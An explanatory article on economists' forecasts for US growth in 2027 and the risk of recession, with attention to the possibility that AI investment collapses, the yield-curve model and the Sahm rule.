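Most forecasters expected the economy to keep growing in 2027, but more slowly. Large banks forecast growth of 1.9% to 2.5%, compared with 2.6% in 2026, according to ifeng. Goldman Sachs forecast 2.7%. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports estimates, based on incoming data, of 2.9% growth in the last quarter of 2026.

The *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School asked economists when the next recession would start, and the most common answer, in results dated 30 November, was 2029 or later. The economists considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. Chinn noted on Econbrowser that such a collapse might be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500's value.

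Redwood also expected no recession, although she thought AI investment would fall by about 10% in 2028. She reasoned that a fall in investment has generally not been enough to cause a recession on its own. The 2001 recession is the obvious exception, though it also had other causes.

The most pessimistic forecasts depended on a crash coming first. The credit-rating firm Fitch warned in September that a sharp fall in shares combined with lower AI investment could push the US into recession and bring global growth below 1% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%* (2026). Bank of America saw a similar danger if AI spending collapsed, and thought the Fed would then have to cut rates. Baker was sure that a bust would badly hurt the economy in the short term, but did not claim to know when it would happen. Pearce thought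 the causes of the next recession were already developing, but still expected 2027 to be a strong year.

Standard indicators pointed to a low risk of recession. The New York Fed's model put the chance of one by October 2027 at 12.4%. The model uses the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, because short-term rates have usually risen above long-term ones before a recession. In early December 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.02% and the two-year yield was 4.8%. For most of 2000, the two-year yield was higher than the ten-year yield.

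Another indicator, the Sahm rule, signals a recession when the three-month average of unemployment rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The indicator stood at zero in October. But a shrinking labor force can keep unemployment down even when hiring is weak, so the rule may signal a recession later than usual.

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting recessions. In February 2001, a month before the recession began, forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed still expected the economy to grow by more than 2% that year.
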